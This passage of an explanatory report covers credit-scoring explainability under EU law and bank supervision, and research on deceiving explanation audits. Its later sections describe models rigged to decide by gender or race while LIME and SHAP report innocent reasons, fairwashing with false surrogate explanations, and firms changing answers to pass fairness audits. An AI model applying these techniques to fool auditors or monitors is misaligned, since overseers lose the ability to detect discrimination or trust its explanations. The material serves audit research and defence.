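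German courts have faced the same difficulty. A Munich appeal court rejected a claim against automated scoring because the claimant had not shown a decision that rested mainly on the score (*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, July 2025). The regional court in Bayreuth made such claims easier to prove (*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). If a business pays for a bureau's scores, the court presumes that its decision rested largely on the score, unless someone proves otherwise. Claimants must still point to a decision, but they do not have to prove how the business reached it.

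### What the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive add

The GDPR right also applies only to decisions that a computer makes alone. If a loan officer reads the score, considers the file and then refuses, the applicant may fall outside Article 22, but under SCHUFA the applicant is still covered if the officer simply follows the score. Two newer laws cover decisions in which people play a larger part.

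| Law | What a person can obtain | Who must provide it | Which decisions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The controller, including a credit bureau whose score is decisive | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | The organisation that uses the system | Decisions with serious effects that rest on the output of most listed high-risk systems | Unclear: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |
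| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and a human review | The lender | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | 20 November 2026 |

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and applies most of its duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, though machinery now follows its own regulation.

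The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A software firm that sells a scoring model is a provider and the bank that buys it is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own model is both. Providers of high-risk systems must document them, make sure the systems keep logs, and give deployers enough information to interpret the output. These duties mostly produce evidence for authorities and deployers. Bordt and colleagues doubted that an early draft of the Act created a duty to explain, but Article 86 of the final version gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer.

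Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a customer in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. The article matters more to an applicant whose loan officer consulted a score but made the decision themselves. But an explanation of "the main elements of the decision" may disclose less than an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the Court of Justice has not yet defined the phrase.

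In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The postponement leaves the starting date of Article 86 uncertain. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, delays only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system. A bank that receives a request for an explanation today could argue that its scoring model is not yet legally high-risk, and that the applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

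Some applicants may have to wait longer. The amended Act covers systems already in use before the high-risk duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could keep it outside the Act for years, depending largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A simple points table might therefore fall outside Article 86, whereas the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind.

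The new Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 is narrower but more practical for borrowers. Governments must write its rules into national law, which lenders then have to follow. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The processing only has to be part of the assessment, so a lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve the result.

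A lender that refuses an application must also tell the applicant, where relevant, that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment. This solves part of the problem in the Austrian mail-order case, since applicants learn that a decision was made and that a computer was involved. The directive does not cover mortgages or, generally, loans above €100,000. It also doesn't count an ordinary monthly phone contract as credit, so the directive would not have helped CK.

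### Pending changes to the GDPR

The changes to the AI Act came from one part of a legislative package called the Digital Omnibus. Another part, still under negotiation, would amend the GDPR. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 rewrote Article 22 but left Article 15(1)(h), which depends on it, unchanged. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A lender could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it.

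That would probably have led to more automated refusals without removing the right to have them explained. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer contained the change to Article 22.

The Commission also proposed changes to Article 12, which sets out how organisations must handle requests. The changes would let a company refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Liberties, a civil liberties group, warns that this would make it harder for people to access their data. A company in Dun & Bradstreet's position might argue that the person requesting an explanation only wanted a phone contract. She could reply that the Court of Justice tied the explanation to her right to contest the decision, which is itself part of data protection law.

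The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026 and will now negotiate with the European Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the present definition of personal data. Until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text and it takes effect, Articles 12, 15 and 22 remain as they were when the Court interpreted them in CK's case.

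## What bank supervisors expect when a model is hard to explain

Bank supervisors, the public authorities that license and inspect banks, want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to notice when one goes wrong, because a bank that misjudges thousands of loans in the same way can fail. They therefore want an explanation of how a model works even if no customer asks for one, but they rarely need to know why it refused a particular loan.

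Suppose a bank trains a model on small-business loans from years when the government paid struggling restaurants to stay open. The model learns that restaurants seldom default, and it predicts well when the bank tests it on other loans from the same years. Once the payments stop, the bank will lend to too many restaurants at interest rates that are too low. The tests would not reveal this problem beforehand, but an explanation showing that the model treats restaurants as safe might prompt someone to ask why.

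### What explanations are for inside a bank

A validator, someone who checks the model but did not build it, should be the one to ask. In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish global explanations from local ones. Validators and supervisors mostly need global explanations, which describe how a model behaves across all cases. A refused applicant needs a local explanation, which covers only her own case.

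Explanations matter even more when a model helps set a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors let some banks calculate their minimum capital with their own models, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to do this for credit risk. A bank can hold less capital if its model predicts smaller losses. This gives it an incentive to prefer optimistic models, which supervisors therefore have reason to distrust. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned in 2001 that a black box that staff don't understand well "does not provide confidence" in a bank's ratings.

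Supervisors also want independent experts to be able to challenge a model. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says that before the 2008 financial crisis banks relied on complex models that underestimated how much losses would move together under extreme stress, and that nobody challenged those models enough. The 2011 US guidance was a response to this. An expert who sees only a model's outputs can confirm that it has been accurate so far, but has little basis for judging whether its assumptions will hold next year.

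Models are harder to explain when they come from suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it included models from other companies. Supervisors disagree about what a bank should do in that position. Under the 2011 US guidance, it could rely more on testing how outputs changed with the inputs and on comparing the results with other models' results. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts validation based on the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to treat a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it.

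### Duties implied by the existing rules

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six documents on model risk management from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of them mention explainability outright, but the paper argues that many of the other duties depend on it:

- Directors and senior managers must understand the models well enough to challenge them.
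- Developers must document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations.
- Validators must judge whether the design is conceptually sound.
- The staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when an output doesn't seem to make sense.

A bank can meet these duties fairly easily when its model is a scorecard. With a deep neural network, it can document the architecture and the training data, but it can't conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs. Under a strict reading of the rules, it might not be allowed to use the network.

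Under the rules, banks should also classify their models by risk and check the riskiest ones most closely. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) lists lack of explainability as one source of complexity. Banks therefore face the heaviest demands for explanation on the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

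Supervisors may also struggle to understand the explanations they receive. The paper cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once, so a complete, faithful explanation of a large model could still be useless to an examiner. It recommends more training for supervisors and acknowledges that even models designed to be readable can be hard to understand.

### Five limits of explanation methods

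The FSI paper lists five weaknesses of explanations that supervisors should know about before they accept one. Two of them are inaccuracy, which Rudin described, and instability, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described.

An explanation may also not hold for a wider population. A validator might study the bank's existing borrowers and conclude that the model relies mainly on cash flow. If the bank then starts lending to newly founded firms, which have little cash flow to measure, the model may rely on something else for them.

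There is also no ground truth, meaning no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Supervisors are used to comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, but they have no equivalent figure to check the claim that cash flow accounted for 40% of a prediction. Tests like FinRegLab's, which change an input and measure the effect on the score, provide partial evidence.

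The last weakness is that a misleading explanation can look plausible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research in which people manipulated black-box models to produce such explanations. A supervisor who reads that a model relies on income and existing debt will probably be reassured, because a sensible loan officer would look at the same things. That also makes it hard for the supervisor to notice when such an explanation is false.

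The paper suggests that banks may need several explanation methods for complex models, since one may not be informative enough. Using several would help most against errors peculiar to one method. It would help less if the methods shared an assumption, such as that inputs are unrelated, because they could then agree and all be wrong.

### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes allow a model that falls short of their explainability standards. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and fall short of the standards only to a limited extent. Supervisors would also consider how risky its use is.

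The bank would have to accept safeguards in return. It might have to test the model frequently, sometimes using outside testers, to check that its outputs are consistent under varying conditions. It would also monitor those outputs, manage its data more carefully and increase human oversight. It could install circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, it would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

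In the restaurant example, these safeguards would probably limit the damage without preventing it. The model would pass a consistency test because it rates restaurants as safe every time. Monitoring would reveal the error when restaurants began to default, but by then the bank would have made the loans. A circuit breaker would help only if someone had set it to respond to a change in government support.

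The paper takes a suggestion from the European Banking Authority that might catch the problem earlier. Supervisors could ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing the two in scenarios with very different inputs. If one scenario removed the government payments, the bank might discover the weakness without any explanation of the model. Somebody would still have to think of that scenario, and they would be more likely to do so if an explanation pointed to restaurants.

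The authors are more cautious about models used to calculate capital. They consider a ban on complex models too blunt, since it would remove a reason for banks to develop models that might measure risk well. As a compromise, supervisors could allow these models only for certain types of risk and loans, or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its required capital below the result of the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, a floor of 75% means the bank must hold €75 million. With a floor of 90% for models that are hard to explain, it would have to hold €90 million.

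The floor works even if nobody understands the model, because it limits how much an error can reduce the bank's capital. It doesn't stop the bank from making bad loans based on the model's output.

### The American guidance of April 2026

The FSI paper recommended that supervisors update their rules for AI and consider explicit standards for explainability. US agencies updated theirs seven months later and asked for less. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. SR 26-2 is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

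Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validators may check whether some models are conceptually sound by examining the theory behind them. For others, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore validate a neural network by comparing it with a simpler model, without producing an attribution.

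The agencies kept the principle of "effective challenge", which they define as critical analysis by experts with the knowledge, the independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. They still expect banks to validate suppliers' models, even if suppliers withhold the code, data or method. A bank may use a model before validating it in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, but should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

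On the same day, the OCC rescinded a more explicit text, the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet's 2021 edition as an example of how to deal with explainability. When a model's soundness was difficult to evaluate, the booklet called for a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. It also told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when they rated a model's risk.

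SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If an examiner finds that nobody at the bank can explain the restaurant model, she can't criticise the bank simply for departing from SR 26-2. She would have to argue that lending on such a model was unsafe or broke a law.

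This may change less in practice than it appears to. The American Banker article points out that the 2011 text was also called guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge their AI. By June 2026, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

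### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, outside SR 26-2 because both are new and changing quickly. They told banks to rely on their own risk management for these systems. The guidance therefore covers a credit model built from decision trees, for which attribution methods work comparatively well, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a refusal. (The duty to give the applicant accurate reasons applies to both.)

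Language models are particularly difficult to validate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that their output can vary for the same input, because they choose each word partly at random, and that banks may never learn how the supplier trained them. The reasons a model writes for its output don't solve this problem, because they may not be the real ones.

The American Banker article supports removing rules that didn't fit these models, but calls it risky not to replace them. Its particular concern is groups of agents that pass work to one another, since one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator, but with a chain of agents, it may be unclear who is responsible for the final result.

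In April, the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. There was no public sign of it by early December 2026. On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses that term for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, not only for systems that surpass people.

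The OCC's framework (2026) advises examiners to look at what could go wrong rather than at how sophisticated a system is. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as one of several factors a bank could consider when classifying a use, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers. The OCC also recognises that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law.

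However, the framework creates no duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks can use it to anticipate an examiner's questions, but not to determine how good an explanation has to be.

State authorities supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella organisation published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, citing growing risks from AI.

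### Other countries and the insurance supervisors

Singapore has taken nearly the opposite approach to scope. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all AI technologies, including generative AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions must have their oversight and risk management systems in place by 7 October 2027 and meet the requirements for controlling AI throughout its life a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

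Institutions in Singapore will also be accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them, which CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) lists among the main expectations. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agentic AI would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). In 2024, MAS observed that there were few established methods for explaining what generative AI produces.

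The PRA's May 2023 principles for banks define explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Banks must understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. By this definition, a SHAP chart that only the data science team can read would not make a model explainable.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) went further in its November 2023 draft guideline, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed before a final version appeared. OSFI expected validators to ensure that the people concerned with a model could understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite the draft for a broad requirement that how a model arrived at an outcome be explainable. They think deep learning would struggle to meet this requirement if it were read strictly.

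The most detailed advice comes from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), in a July 2025 paper that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. The IAIS wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations from insurers, especially where AI materially affects customers or an insurer's solvency. One of its concerns is that an insurer might underprice a risk for years because nobody can see how the model sets the price.

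The IAIS gives insurers several options. They could use simple models alone, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional calculations. They could also allow a complex model only if it is used with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. If the risk is high or the tools are too weak, they could consider a simpler model. For highly complex systems that they can't explain well enough, they should consider extra safeguards, such as better data management and human oversight, and document them. This last option resembles the FSI's waiver, but the IAIS does not require proof that the complex model performs much better.

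### Do strict duties protect banks or deprive them of better models?

In 2021, US agencies asked the industry about its use of machine learning. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, a Risk.net article, reported that some bankers already feared new rules could hold back promising models in areas from lending decisions to stress tests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues share part of this concern, because a bank that can't use its most accurate model may manage its risks less well. The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation.

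A duty to explain can also count against a model whose results are accurate but unfamiliar. Dutch supervisors pointed out in 2024 that capital rules require a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive", although AI sometimes produces unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates. A validator who rejected every surprising pattern would remove some valid patterns along with the errors.

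By contrast, OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, like Rudin, doubt that complex models always predict better than interpretable ones. If they are right, a bank gives up little accuracy by choosing an interpretable model. A bank doesn't need to settle the general question, because it can build both kinds of model and compare them on its own loans. If the complex model is barely more accurate, the gain does little to justify the loss of explanation.

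Strict explanation requirements are harder to justify because explanation methods have weaknesses. A bank that runs SHAP on an opaque model and files the charts may satisfy a rule without understanding the model any better. Strict requirements protect the bank more reliably if they lead it to use a model that people can interpret directly, or to run tests that could show an explanation is wrong.

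Supervisors should also insist more on explanations when a model's mistakes would take longer to show up in its results. Customers tend to report card fraud within days or weeks, so a bank can judge an opaque fraud detector largely by its record. Mortgages may take years to default, and a model that estimates losses in a severe recession might not be tested by one for a decade or more. Past accuracy is much weaker evidence that such a model works, which is a good reason to be stricter about capital models than about fraud alerts. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. But a bank can identify those uses correctly only if it knows what its models could get wrong.

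## A credit model that passes an explanation audit and still discriminates

A credit model that discriminates can still look fair to an auditor who runs LIME or SHAP on it and checks whether sex, race or an obvious proxy appears among the main reasons for its decisions. Both tools work out those reasons partly by running the model on invented applicants, which the model can treat quite differently from real ones.

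### Why the invented people matter

LIME creates its invented people by randomly altering the applicant's details. SHAP, as most people use it, keeps some of the applicant's details and takes the rest from members of the reference group. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this splicing in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If the age comes from one person and the work history from another, the result may be a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. The training data contain nobody like that, so they don't determine what the model predicts for such a person.

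Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from income and home value, in thousands of dollars, and nearly every customer resembles one of two people. One earns 30, has a home worth 100 and gets a predicted risk of 0.8. The other earns 150, has a home worth 900 and gets 0.1. To explain the difference of 0.7, SHAP also needs predictions for the two mixtures, which almost never occur among real customers. Two models could agree about everyone who applies and disagree about the mixtures:

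| Income | Home value | Found among customers? | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 900 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 900 | Almost never | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 150 | 100 | Almost never | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With two inputs, the Shapley value averages over only two orders. Starting from the richer customer, SHAP can lower the income first and the home value second, or the other way round. Let $a$ be the prediction for (30, 900) and $b$ the prediction for (150, 100). Lowering the income moves the risk from 0.1 to $a$ in the first order, and from $b$ to 0.8 in the second, so its share is

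$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a - 0.1) + (0.8 - b)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 + a - b).$$

Income gets the whole 0.7 in model A, and home value gets all of it in model B. If the two mixtures had the same score, whatever it was, each input would get 0.35. The attribution depends entirely on $a$ and $b$, which don't affect any real customer's decision.

Suppose that home values in the lender's area are closely correlated with race. An auditor might accept model A, which seems to rely on income, and object to model B, even though the two models reject the same applicants.

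Frye and colleagues showed that this is a general problem. If a person's other details reveal their sex, any model that uses sex can be replaced by one that makes no direct use of it and still gives every real person the same result. They trained two neural networks to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The networks agreed on 98.5% of the data, but the commonly used Shapley estimate for sex was zero in the second network.

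The versions of SHAP for tree models, which many lenders use, have the same problem. Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP gave roughly the same results as splicing. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that interventional Shapley values also require predictions for combinations that may lie outside the training data.

When Frye and colleagues computed Shapley values from realistic combinations only, the values described both census networks similarly. In the two-input example, income and home value would then share the credit equally in both models. But home value would also get half the credit in a formula that contained only income. An adverse action notice based on these values could therefore wrongly name a factor that the lender never considered.

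### A model that decided by gender

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately exploit the invented people. They used three public data sets: German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida) and Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities). For German Credit, they started with a rule that classified applicants as good or bad customers by gender alone. The rules for the other two data sets used only race. They then built models that mostly followed these rules for real cases but caused LIME and SHAP to report other reasons.

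The researchers set aside a tenth of each data set for testing. In the credit test, LIME's top reason was the size of the loan payments relative to income for 91% of applicants. SHAP's explanations were misleading for 85%. An auditor reading these explanations would probably have concluded that the model used affordability to make its decisions.

The attack on LIME was more complete than the attack on SHAP. The credit model aimed at LIME followed the gender rule for every test applicant, but the one aimed at SHAP did so for only 80%, so some of the change in SHAP's explanations may reflect a real change in the decisions. On the COMPAS data, SHAP failed to rank race first in 84% of cases when the false explanation involved one innocent input, but in only 67% when it involved two. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the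 difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the attribution over several inputs.

Changing LIME's settings did not help the auditor. Running both LIME and SHAP would have helped somewhat, because on the COMPAS data, models designed to distort LIME's explanations did not distort SHAP's. Models designed to distort SHAP's explanations also distorted LIME's to varying degrees.

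### Can a quality score expose a false explanation?

An auditor could also test the explanation itself. One common measure, PGI, is how much the model's output changes when the auditor alters the inputs that the explanation ranks as important. The change should be large. A companion measure, PGU, does the same for the unimportant inputs, where the output should hardly change. Like LIME and SHAP, both measures therefore depend on the model's outputs for invented people.

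In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) compared these measures with their own, AXE, which never runs the model on invented people. To check a claim that gender was the main reason for a decision, AXE finds the real people most similar to the applicant in gender alone and uses the model's decisions about them to predict its decision about her. If these predictions are usually right across many applicants, gender gets a high score.

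The researchers recreated ten models of the kind Slack and colleagues built, using the same three data sets. They wrote competing explanations by hand, some naming the true reason (gender or race) and others the false one. A measure failed if a false reason scored at least as high as the true one. The middle columns of the table give the scores for the German Credit model built to fool LIME. Higher scores are better, including for PGU, whose sign the researchers reversed.

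| Measure | Score of the true reason | Score of the false reason | Failures across ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | 0.032 | 0.148 | 3 |
| PGU, sign reversed | −0.486 | −0.536 | 7 |
| AXE | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0 |

The earlier and longer paper on AXE, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), explains why the alternatives to AXE fail. PGI becomes almost the same calculation as LIME when the altered copies are chosen suitably, so a model that misleads LIME is likely to mislead PGI too. In a wider comparison on four data sets, including one on home-equity credit, PGI and PGU also gave good scores to a method that ranked the inputs at random.

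These failures matter for the test FinRegLab recommends for adverse action notices, because it also relies on altered applicant data. The test can catch unintentional errors, but a model built to behave differently for unrealistic applicants might pass it.

AXE achieved its perfect record on a test that was easy in one respect, because a single input decided almost everything. About 69% of the people in the German Credit data are men, so guessing that the model favoured every applicant would be right about 69% of the time. The false reason's score of 0.680 is roughly the same as the score from that guess. In a model that gave gender a small weight among 30 other inputs, the true and false reasons would probably score much closer together.

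The auditor also has to think of the true reason before AXE can score it. AXE would not settle the example with income and home value, because each separates the real customers perfectly, so both would get top scores.

### Fairwashing

Researchers use the term fairwashing for explanations that make an unfair model look fair, an idea *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced to machine learning. The models of Slack and colleagues are one example, but a firm can also leave its model unchanged and falsify only the explanation. When asked to account for its decisions, the firm might provide a short list of rules that supposedly imitates the model. The auditor can then check the rules' fidelity to the model.

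Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that that check is weak. They trained several kinds of complex model on each of four data sets, then searched for simple models that agreed with the complex ones as often as possible while showing a smaller gap between groups. They repeated this ten times with different samples. In data on 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users, they found simple models that matched more than 90% of the complex models' decisions with less than half the unfairness.

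The credit card result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the complex models' predicted default rates differed between men and women by only two or three percentage points, which left little unfairness to hide. In census data on income, the gap was 16 or 17 points, and the simple models showed less than half of the unfairness while matching over 92% of the complex models' predictions. On the COMPAS data, where the racial gap was 24 to 28 points, they matched over 81%.

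Aïvodji and colleagues found that most of the false explanations worked about as well on people the firm didn't expect, so an auditor couldn't rely on testing such people to catch them. The explanations often worked for other models too. In one census example, an explanation written for a neural network matched 95% of its decisions and between 93% and 95% of the decisions of three other models. A bank could therefore replace its credit model and keep using the old false explanation.

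### Why honest explanations also hide unfairness

Detection is difficult partly because an honest explanation can also make a model look fairer than it is. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved this for explanations that are simple models. Suppose the explanation reproduces a share $T$ of the real approvals and wrongly turns a share $F$ of the refusals into approvals, at the same rates for both groups. If $\Delta_B$ is the real gap in approval rates, the explanation shows a gap of

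$$\Delta_I = (T - F)\,\Delta_B.$$

Suppose a bank approves 70% of men and 50% of women, and its explanation correctly reproduces 90% of approvals and 90% of refusals in each group, so $T$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.1. The explanation then predicts approval for 66% of men and 50% of women, and the apparent gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 without anyone trying to hide it. The explanation would show the full gap only if it matched the model on every decision.

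A dishonest explanation can shrink the gap further by making different mistakes for men and women. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares the explanation's error rates in the two groups and flags it when they differ by more than a set threshold. The detector needs only the decisions, the explanation and each person's group, so an auditor who doesn't know the applicants' race or sex can't use it.

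The detector's usefulness depends on its threshold. It was tested against a firm that knew how it worked, using a model of the COMPAS data with a racial gap of 21.4 points. At a threshold of 0.2, the firm could present an explanation with no gap and go undetected. At 0.1, the fairest explanation that went undetected still showed a gap of 10.7 points, so the firm could hide half of the unfairness. An auditor can lower the threshold further, but below some level the detector will start to flag honest firms whose explanations are merely imperfect.

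LIME and SHAP explanations can be misleading in the same way even when nobody has rigged the model. If a bank retrains its credit model and the new version happens to treat the mixtures of income and home value differently, the main reason given to a refused applicant could change without anyone intending it. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, a Shapley explanation could be highly misleading even if the model is perfectly accurate for every realistic applicant.

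Frye and colleagues measured how often this happens using 10,000 artificial cases with 20 inputs each. In 1% of the cases, the first five inputs broke a pattern that all the others followed. A model learned to find these odd cases with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should have ranked those five inputs highest. The common Shapley estimate failed to rank them highest for a quarter of the cases when the data contained little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. It failed because splicing broke the pattern in ordinary cases too, which turned them into odd ones. The artificial inputs were much more closely related than those in a typical credit file, so these error rates probably overstate the problem for lenders.

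### How likely a lender is to do this

No lender is publicly known to have falsified explanations like this. The evidence comes from experiments, but there are many. Baniecki and Biecek reviewed more than 50 papers on attacks against explanations and fairness measures.

Firms in other industries have changed what regulators could see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library, which Japanese regulators were searching for fraudulent ads. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up, so the regulators saw fewer fraudulent ads than Meta's users did.

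A lender would take a considerable risk by rigging a model. It would need help from its engineers, any of whom could report it, and the code would be strong evidence of intent if an examiner found it. Choosing the most convenient of several honest explanations is easier and safer. But US lenders have more to gain from a clean explanation now that claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require proof of intent. An attribution that ranked sex as the most important factor would help an applicant prove it.

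Popoola and Sheppard argue that all post-hoc explanations carry a built-in risk of fairwashing, so they can never certify that a model reasons fairly. The experiments support the claim about certification, because a model that decides almost entirely by gender can still produce a clean LIME or SHAP result. But when an explanation does reveal a problem, it is still worth investigating, and auditors also have other evidence.

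### Counting outcomes

The gender rule in Slack and colleagues' credit example gave the favourable result only to one group. An auditor with a list of applicants, their gender and the results could have found this discrimination in minutes without explaining any decisions.

However, outcome statistics can't show why two groups fare differently. A bank that approves 70% of men and 50% of women may be penalising women, or it may be responding to differences in income and debt. The auditor would have to compare men and women with similar finances, and any remaining difference would still be unexplained.

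Firms can falsify outcome statistics too, if the auditor relies on the firm to supply the answers. Suppose an auditor sends a bank 400 test cases, half men and half women, and the approval gap is one point above the permitted limit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that the bank can pass by changing two answers, because each change moves one group's approval rate by half a point. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the 400 cases, and the bank can't tell which ones, the chance of catching it is about 10%. Hiding a 10-point excess would take 20 changed answers and raise that chance to about 64%.

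A bank could also answer every test case truthfully and change its model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness a firm could add without changing its answers to the audited cases. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the auditor checks 200 people, chosen as well as possible, the bank could later widen the gap by 50 points by changing its decisions about the others. If the auditor checks 400, the bank could widen it by only 10 points.

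This calculation assumes a bank that can change any decision. When Verma and colleagues tested this with ordinary models on data sets that included German Credit, a firm could do less damage than the theory allows, but larger audits did not remove the problem entirely.

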